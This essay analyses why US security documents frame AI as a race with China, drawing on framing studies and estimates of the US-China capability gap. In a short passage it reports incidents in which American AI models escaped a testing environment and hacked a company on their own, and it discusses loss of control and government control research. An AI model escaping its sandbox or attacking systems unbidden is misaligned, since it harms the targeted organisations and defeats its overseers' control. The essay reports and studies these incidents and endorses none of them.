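# Why national security documents treat advanced AI as a race to win

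## Two ways of describing a dangerous technology

In national security documents, a government sets out the dangers it sees and what it plans to do about them. Since the late 2010s, American officials have written more about artificial intelligence (AI) in these documents, mostly presenting it as a contest with China that the United States must win. They write much less about catastrophic risk, the chance that the technology itself leads to mass death or to humanity losing control of its future. Why do officials describe AI as a race more than as a hazard, and does talking and planning in terms of a race make a catastrophe more likely?

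### One capability, described twice

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find flaws in software and exploit or patch them better than almost any human researcher. Anthropic gave it only to selected American technology companies, so that they could strengthen their defences.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote about the model in *China's own Mythos is coming*, published in the Financial Times. He called such systems the most capable cyberweapons ever built. He estimated that China's best models trailed the American ones by about seven months, which gave the United States that long to repair its digital infrastructure before China could attack it with something equivalent. Most of his proposals target China. He wanted Washington to stop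 all exports of AI chips to China, require licences for large chip orders anywhere in the world, cut Chinese firms off from American models and from American chips in the cloud, and halt sales of the machines that make advanced chips. He thought these steps could extend the American lead to 18 months or more.

In June the heads of six cyber security agencies described the same kind of capability in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). (The NSA is the American electronic intelligence agency; the Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence.) The agency heads were as urgent as McGuire and expected the change within months, but they wrote about "malicious actors" in general, for whom AI makes attacks easier and quicker, and named no rival state. They recommended that possible victims disconnect systems that need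 not be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in, and rehearse for a breach.

Race framing means presenting AI mainly as a contest between states in which the chief danger is falling behind a rival. Hazard framing means presenting it mainly as a source of harm to be managed, whoever builds it. Following the agencies' advice helps protect a hospital against both a Chinese intelligence service and a criminal gang. McGuire's export controls might delay a Chinese model, which patching cannot do, but they would do little about a gang using an American one.

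Hardly anyone uses one framing alone. McGuire wants the extra months for patching, and he also favours talks with Beijing about guardrails. DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos* reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was thankful that American companies were ahead of Chinese ones, but added that the government would have to deal with such models even without that lead. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says in a single sentence that advanced AI strengthens the nation and also brings new security problems.

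It is easier to tell which framing governs when the two conflict. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 interview with Froman (2026), McGuire discussed incidents in which American models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped a testing environment and hacked a company on their own. He called for rules to make all advanced systems safe, but thought that rules which let China narrow the gap would be very hard to pass and perhaps unwise. He warned that a president might soon have to choose between stopping such behaviour and keeping the American lead. His answer was to widen the lead first and use the time gained to regulate, which made the hazard another reason to race.

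### Loss of control, AGI and superintelligence

The hazards differ in kind. The Five Eyes statement concerns people misusing AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates such misuse from malfunctions, which include loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe it must be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term only where there is "no clear path to regaining control", and the causes can include a human decision to let a system loose. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader and covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The hacking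 incidents come close to the European definition, but nothing in McGuire's account suggests that they met the Singapore one.

Much of the dispute concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Writers on the race often fail to distinguish the two. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a July 2025 essay by Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Mitre, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, describes AGI as an AI that could "outthink the smartest humans", which is nearer to superintelligence. The distinction matters because a country would gain far less from a machine that does office work as well as a clerk than from one that plans better than any military staff.

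Recent American official usage has made this worse. In September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order gives the new term the old legal meaning, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. For now, an agency that promises American leadership in Super Intelligence may be referring to ordinary software such as a route planner. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

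### Three meanings of "race"

A classic arms race takes place between militaries, and scholars usually measure it by how fast spending or forces grow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied that measure to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely interdependent policies, raise their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

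Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably fit the description of the rivals, but the Pentagon's spending on AI was too small to fit. One estimate put its AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of over $700 billion. For AI alone to raise the growth of such a budget from 5 to 10 per cent, the Pentagon would have had to spend about $35 billion more on it in one year, seven times what it was then spending on AI.

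That figure is old and covers only one of the two countries. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the defence budget, which would not change his conclusion. It is harder to decide what to count as arms. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which is not far short of the whole defence budget Scharre used for comparison. Scharre argued in 2021 that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that most private investment has nothing to do with weapons, so counting it makes the word "arms" fit even worse. That argument is weaker now that a commercial company has built something that a former security official calls a cyberweapon. These numbers still don't amount to an AI arms race by Wallace's test, but the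 test may be applied to the wrong budget.

Scharre worried that militaries that believe they are in a race will field systems before testing them properly. He cited the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. He advised governments to avoid claiming that there is an "AI arms race", because such claims could encourage other states to take the same shortcuts.

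"Race" can also mean a contest to adopt a general-purpose technology, the sense Scharre finds most plausible. He compares it to industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia, which did not. Military power followed wealth. Such a contest runs for decades, and coming second may do a country little harm, although lagging far behind is ruinous.

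Kahl and Mitre split the contest with China further, into five races:

- to innovate, which is the race for AGI;
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- to spread it through the economy;
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards;
- to the bottom, as each side cuts corners on safety to keep up.

Kahl and Mitre saw a narrow American lead in innovation and a weaker position elsewhere. The Pentagon buys slowly, China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and American firms neglect poorer countries where Chinese suppliers offer "good enough" systems. The race to the bottom is different because a country can do well only by staying out of it. To guard against it, they recommended rehearsing for disasters, including AI that escapes control, and cooperating narrowly with China on safety.

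Their scheme improves on the picture of a single sprint but keeps much of its vocabulary. Four of the five races are still races to win, and the fifth contains all the hazards. Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), rejecting the idea of a single finish line and a single victor. He expected each country to lead in different parts of the field.

The meaning of "race" with the highest stakes is a sprint to AGI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible and deny Beijing the means to follow. This belief rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The technology writer Dan Wang,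 whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two ways of gaining such a lead. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's command systems, or it might improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, deny that any such line exists. They argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that weapons technology has always spread to rivals able to build it, so a lead brings only a temporary advantage. To make it permanent, the leader would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should say so openly.

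Arbel and Tokson add that a fast leader in AI may help its followers advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed others that the approach worked at scale, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Followers can also copy a leader more directly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from its models.

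Arbel and Tokson name some exceptions. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips. Those leads depend on factories and unwritten know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers and through researchers who move between companies. Self-improving AI is the more serious exception. They doubt that it would produce a lasting lead, because returns usually diminish and because electricity and hardware would become the bottleneck. They think rivals may be better placed than American laboratories to supply both, and they point to China's lead in making solar panels. This is probably the weakest part of their argument, since it is a forecast about a process that nobody has yet seen from start to finish.

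The leakiness of AI also supports more than one policy. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips and on data taken from American laboratories. McGuire fully accepts that AI leaks, and he concludes from such cases that Washington should plug the leaks. The right policy depends on whether the leader stays ahead long enough to turn its lead into something irreversible. Wang makes nearly this point when he writes that American laboratories would probably not keep superintelligence to themselves for long unless the advantage were immediately decisive. Seven months is enough time to patch a great many servers, but Arbel and Tokson think it is not enough to disarm a nuclear power, since many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network.

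Roggeveen adds that the sprint picture fits best if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival, which is a judgement about politics rather than technology. In the Second World War it mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War.

Anyone who makes that judgement will find ordinary caution hard to justify. Security scholars use the word securitisation for the political act of presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Arbel and Tokson don't use the word, but they describe the result when they write that governments weigh costs against benefits for medicines, power stations and cars, and that framing AI as a race exempts it from the same treatment. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving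 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. An issue can be securitised whether or not the threat is real, and people on both sides do it. Senator Bernie Sanders securitised AI as a hazard when he declared it a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### Who writes security documents, and for whom

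In the United States, several government bodies write these documents. The intelligence agencies produce a yearly threat assessment, which the director of ODNI, the office that oversees them, also presents to Congress in person. ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is written for the president, the cabinet, policymakers and members of the armed forces. The White House writes strategies and orders. A January 2025 order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write him an action plan on AI. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, writes strategies that set out what the armed forces should buy and build. Congress sometimes appoints a temporary commission, such as the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report ran to over 700 pages.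 Scharre praised the report for including a full chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war alongside its proposals for competing.

Nearly all these readers command forces, grant export licences or vote on budgets, so they can do something about a rival. The Five Eyes agencies addressed their statement to company boards and executives, who can do nothing about China's chip supply but can replace an old server. McGuire and the agencies may describe the danger differently in part simply because they were writing for different readers.

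## How far competition dominates the documents

Competition with other states is prominent in three recent U.S. government documents. In October 2024 the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave departments a long list of tasks, many with deadlines. The Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July 2025. In March 2026 the 18 agencies of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published their Annual Threat Assessment, which devotes about one of its more than 30 pages to AI. The three documents differ more in their coverage of AI's hazards.

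### The rival and the prize

The Action Plan uses the most race language, and has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In their introduction, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, liken the contest to the space race and call the plan a "roadmap to victory". They expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The contest they describe is much more about adoption and supply than about reaching AGI first. The plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, and the only thing the advisers call dangerous in their introduction is the Biden administration's record on AI. Many of the plan's recommendations are ordinary industrial policy, such as quicker permits for data centres and a bigger electricity grid.

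Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the legal site Lawfare, described the policy as a bid for supremacy in the race with China. That is a natural reading, but the White House names China only when discussing censorship in Chinese models, the growth of China's electricity grid, and Chinese influence on international standards. Elsewhere it writes of "adversaries", "rivals" and "competitors".

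The intelligence agencies are more direct, calling China "the most capable competitor" in AI and reporting that it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030, using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. They write that leadership gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", but don't explain what the advantage consists of or how long it would last, two points that Arbel and Tokson dispute.

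On the same page, the agencies observe that the American lead, including in chip design, is driving other powers to build their own AI industries. In their chapter on space, they warn that better American satellites will pose a "security dilemma" for competitors, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. They expect competitors to respond with new weapons and more aggressive strategies. The agencies apply this idea to American satellites but not to American AI.

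The Biden administration expressed much the same worry in milder words. It warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless the government adopted AI with "responsible speed", and that competitors might soon commit resources that American developers could not match without government help. It told departments to speed up visas for AI specialists, plan for large computing facilities and guard American laboratories against foreign spies. Competition was therefore well established in these documents before President Trump returned to office.

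### Hazards that get a page and hazards that get a sentence

Passages on hazards fill roughly three of the Action Plan's 23 pages. In the most concrete one, the White House warns that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. It wants every institution with federal research funding to use only synthetic DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and it wants the government to enforce this rather than take the institutions' word for it. The argument for this requirement rests on the hazard and doesn't involve China, even though the plan as a whole is about winning a race.

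The White House mixes the two framings in its passage on testing. It wants government scientists to work with developers to find out whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One reason it gives is that America leads, so the dangers in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. It also wants the scientists to check foreign models for backdoors and report on the state of international competition.

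The White House admits that technologists often cannot explain why an advanced AI model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. Many AI safety researchers would agree with the diagnosis and welcome the funding. But the White House justifies the research on the grounds that it would allow fuller use of AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It does not discuss what an unpredictable system might do if people deployed it anyway.

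The intelligence agencies' page on AI and the paragraph introducing it contain three sentences on hazards. The agencies warn in general terms that new technologies bring risks that need to be analyzed and mitigated from the outset. They also call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines", and ask for careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before military and intelligence applications are widely used. They do not describe how control might fail or how likely that is.

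This brevity looks odd because, on the next page, the agencies describe the danger of a quantum computer more powerful than any country has yet built. Such a machine could break the encryption that protects financial, medical and government data. They also name the defence, which is encryption that it could not break. Codebreaking may be easier to write about, because mathematicians know what a quantum computer would do to today's encryption, while nobody can specify a loss of control so precisely.

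The Biden administration's document devoted far more space to hazards. Its section on managing risks to safety, security and trustworthiness runs to about five pages, longer than its sections on promoting American AI and protecting it from spies combined. It warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". It also gave the AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the building of other models that could do the same.

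Those last two items come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Action Plan or the agencies' page on AI. But the tests depended on the companies' cooperation, and the memorandum, like the later documents, does not explain how people might lose control of an AI system. The administration also defended testing partly as essential to preserving American leadership, and defended leadership partly because it would help like-minded countries limit misuse and accidents. Under this reasoning, safety and leadership never conflict, so the memorandum gives little guidance for cases in which they do.

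Nine months later the Trump White House kept the testing body but gave it a new name without the word "safety". The list of things to test for still included cyberattacks and weapons, but no longer included autonomy.

The threat assessments have changed as well. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the latest edition with the previous two and found AI far more prominent. In 2024 the agencies wrote about fake content, mass surveillance and the possibility that AI would help develop new chemical weapons. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes, but by 2026 disinformation had almost disappeared from the assessment. Defense One mentioned this alongside the Trump administration's wider campaign against efforts to police misinformation. If that campaign explains the change, attention to a hazard can fall for unrelated reasons even as attention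 to the technology rises. The agencies' leaders still talk about misuse. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators about extortionists who had used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions.

### What researchers have counted

Another reader might pick different passages, so it helps that some researchers have counted how often themes appear. The study closest to this question is *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025). They collected 25 texts, which they call speech acts, from American government bodies, from scientists and technical organisations, and from CNN and the New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", taking the first codes from securitisation theory and adding others after a first round of reading. Then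 they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

Over the whole collection, "security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. These totals may overstate how common hazard framing is among officials, because they include scientists who were warning about extinction, and a passage about "risk" may concern the risk of falling behind. Comparing individual documents is more useful. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3 per cent of the codes were "regulation" and 1.6 per cent "militarization". In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, dated to 2019 in the study, "regulation" made up 3.3 per cent and "militarization" 10.7 per cent, and there were 696 references to China. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, "militarization" reached 43.7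 per cent.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate shapes its language, so defence bodies write about adversaries and civilian ones about managing risk. They also suggest that the party in power matters, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Their sample can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same numbers. The document with the most language about regulation came from a Democratic president giving orders across the whole government, while the commission was a security body reporting during a Republican presidency.

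The two researchers found that the code "catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times but never with "militarization". The scientists' joint statements used "catastrophic" repeatedly, unlike the American government documents. At least in this collection, discussions of catastrophe and of armed forces hardly overlapped. The researchers finished revising their article in June 2025, a month before the Action Plan, so their figures do not cover the second Trump administration.

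Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published two older counts, both of news coverage. For *Mainframes* (2020), they searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a race between states or companies. They also sorted these descriptions by whether their purpose was to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the race idea itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. In the United States, the people most often linked with motivational uses came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon. The number of articles with race language grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015.

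A year later Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 outlets. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and used keywords to sort them into four frames:

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

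Of the four frames, killer robots is the closest to catastrophic risk, since its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". Competition frames outnumbered it by more than seven to one in 2020. Two details weaken this result. More than 95 per cent of the articles on AI contained none of the four frames, and many of those were ordinary business reports. About 30 per cent of the competition frames came from three services that distribute press releases, because a company's boast about its battle with a competitor counted the same as a general warning about China.

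None of these studies measures a full set of American security documents or congressional hearings. In *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) designed a method for coding official documents by the setting of each government's story about AI (hostile, competitive or cooperative), how other powers appear in it, and what the government plans to do. They published preliminary results only for China. In 15 Chinese policy documents, they found a mostly economic story of competition, some mention of risks, and almost no direct reference to the United States. The coders had to infer whom phrases like "major developed countries" meant. Anyone coding the Action Plan would have to make similar inferences, because simply counting the word "China" would greatly understate the plan's focus on China.

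Findings also depend on how researchers define their terms. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that researchers who study metaphors in politics define and measure them inconsistently. The same problem arises with "race". Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, separate "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war", because only the last two present the rivalry as a security threat. A study that pools the four terms will find more security framing than one that keeps them apart.

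A document's orders, deadlines and funding show its priorities better than even a perfect count of its words. The phrase "Winning the Race" doesn't require anyone to do anything, while the rule on synthetic DNA takes up only one bullet point in the Action Plan but would bind every laboratory with a federal grant.

The Biden administration's memorandum also has a classified annex, and the intelligence agencies offer policymakers more detail in private. Officials may discuss loss of control at length there. But the only annex subject named in the public memorandum is how to counter adversaries' use of AI, which suggests that the annex focuses even more on rivalry than the public text does.

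### The pattern to explain

In public documents from 2024 to 2026, American officials write about the dangers of AI as well as the competition. They describe the competition in detail, including a rival, a target date, the rival's strengths and many countermeasures. They treat attacks that people might carry out with AI, especially biological and cyber attacks, as practical problems with practical remedies. They give loss of control a few sentences or an item on a list of tests, and don't explain how it might happen. They hardly mention AGI, and in one prominent case it was a goal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project to build it.

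A good explanation of why these documents focus on competition has to allow for the exceptions. The memorandum's tests for autonomy show that a security document can deal with the hazard of AI acting on its own. The DARPA programme shows that a White House intent on winning will still propose research on control. The Five Eyes statement names no rival. The explanation also has to account for why the fear of losing ground persisted between October 2024 and July 2025 while the attention to AI acting on its own changed, even though the agencies' missions and the rival stayed much the same.

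## How the United States measures Chinese AI, and the DeepSeek shock

The simplest explanation for the race language is that the rivalry is real and China is close behind. If so, officials are largely describing the facts. But how close China is depends a good deal on the measure. American officials and analysts mostly use four: test scores converted into months of lag, the government's own tests, counts of chips, and the judgement of intelligence agencies.

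### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, that testers give to many models. To express the capability gap in months, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score and finds when an American model first did as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this calculation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the countries. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until the follower releases something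 better. The lag measured for a model is therefore lowest on the day it launches.

The stand-in is imperfect. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models by about three months.

Public benchmarks also tend to make trailing models look closer to the leader than they are. Their questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers choose which results to publish. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private ones but only 4 to 6 on the public ones. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60 per cent of it used private questions or withheld answers. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old index and by 12 on the new one. The company also changed the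 subjects and the difficulty, so secrecy may not account for the whole difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat every American model on one of the new index's nine tests.

Sampling error is larger than most headlines suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, combines many benchmarks into one index and puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months. Its score for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April 2026, was 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The errors for different models are probably correlated, because the models are tested on many of the same benchmarks, and this would make the gap less uncertain than the range suggests. Still, a change in the estimated lag from five months to four could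 easily be noise.

The meaning of a gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving, so the gap in ability can widen while the gap in months holds steady. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By this measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can manage doubles about every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the doubling time halved, the same 4.4 months would mean tasks about three times as long.

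All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

### How CAISI tests a Chinese model

The American government runs its own tests of Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its staff download the models and run them on their own servers, so they don't have to trust the developers' figures. They use item response theory to combine the results, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty.

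Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4 performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

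The method compresses a model's strengths and weaknesses into a single ability, and V4's are very uneven. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent or more, which leaves almost no room for a difference to show. Most of the gap comes from a few harder tests:

- solving hacking puzzles, 32 per cent against 71;
- rewriting programs in another language, 44 against 78;
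- abstract reasoning, 46 against 79.

A different mix of subjects would have produced a different number of months. The wording of instructions also affects scores. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the models a prompt that the Chinese company Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

A government laboratory might also want its own country to win, but CAISI committed to the V4 benchmarks before it knew the results. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which an agency trying to flatter American companies would have had little reason to publicize.

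### One model, four gaps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested V4, but only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. In the second, they attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. These two tests, CAISI's figure and DeepSeek's own give four estimates for V4.

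| Measure of DeepSeek V4 Pro | American model used for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (similar) | about 2 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (similar) | 5 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 (similar) | about 8 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (V4 did worse) | more than 7 months |

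The last gap has no upper limit because V4 performed worse than a model seven months older, which was not the best at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI gives this result less weight than those from the short tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its testing slightly underrates open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

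The estimates are largely compatible. Chinese developers have nearly caught up on the self-contained problems that make up most public benchmarks, but are further behind at long jobs, where one bad step can stall everything that follows. Long jobs are probably the better guide for a security official, because attacking a real power company is more like attacking the simulated network than taking an exam. But a speaker can still quote the two-month estimate to alarm an audience or the eight-month estimate to reassure it.

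### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing capacity, or compute, so analysts also count chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert the counts into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. They divide each chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings can use, then combined this with company documents and assumptions about which Huawei chips are inside to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates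 the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

Every step can go wrong. Cooling equipment shows how much heat a building could remove, but it is weak evidence of how busy the chips are. Peak speed leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, where the real difference may be bigger than the count suggests. Comparing the largest site in each country leaves out the rest of each country's computing capacity. A survey of Huawei's buildings would also miss the American chips that Chinese companies have rented abroad or obtained through smugglers.

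Estimates of chip production avoid some of these problems and support the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. The two estimates differ widely, but both put Huawei far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of fast memory to ease by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period.

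The US government helped create the compute gap and could shrink it by allowing more chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029.

### What intelligence agencies can add

Spies could in principle learn what the other methods miss, such as unreleased models, secret data centres or a government's plans for them. But the agencies' 2026 public assessment gives no figure for the gap, and readers cannot check the evidence behind it. Outside experts are often just as vague. In April 2026 Chan told the House committee on China that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more", which fits nearly every row of the table above. Such a loose estimate is little help in deciding whether the United States has time to test a model properly before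 releasing it.

### January 2025

These measures matter most when there is a surprise, and the biggest so far came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model with open weights. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, later scored V3 at 94.1 on a combined scale, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months old when V3 came out. V3 was impressive, but a lag of that length was ordinary, and few people outside the industry noticed the release.

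DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. It roughly covered one final, successful run, but many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

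On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1. R1 was built on V3 and was free to download, and within a week DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Many investors had concluded that if a few million dollars bought a model this good, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

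The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. American companies soon cited DeepSeek when they lobbied Washington. The Sputnik comparison was poor in an important respect, because the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, whereas DeepSeek matched something an American company had been selling for months. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days.

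In April 2025 the House committee on China described DeepSeek as a profound threat to national security in a report titled *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers to suit the Communist Party and copying American models. It also reported that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips under export restrictions.

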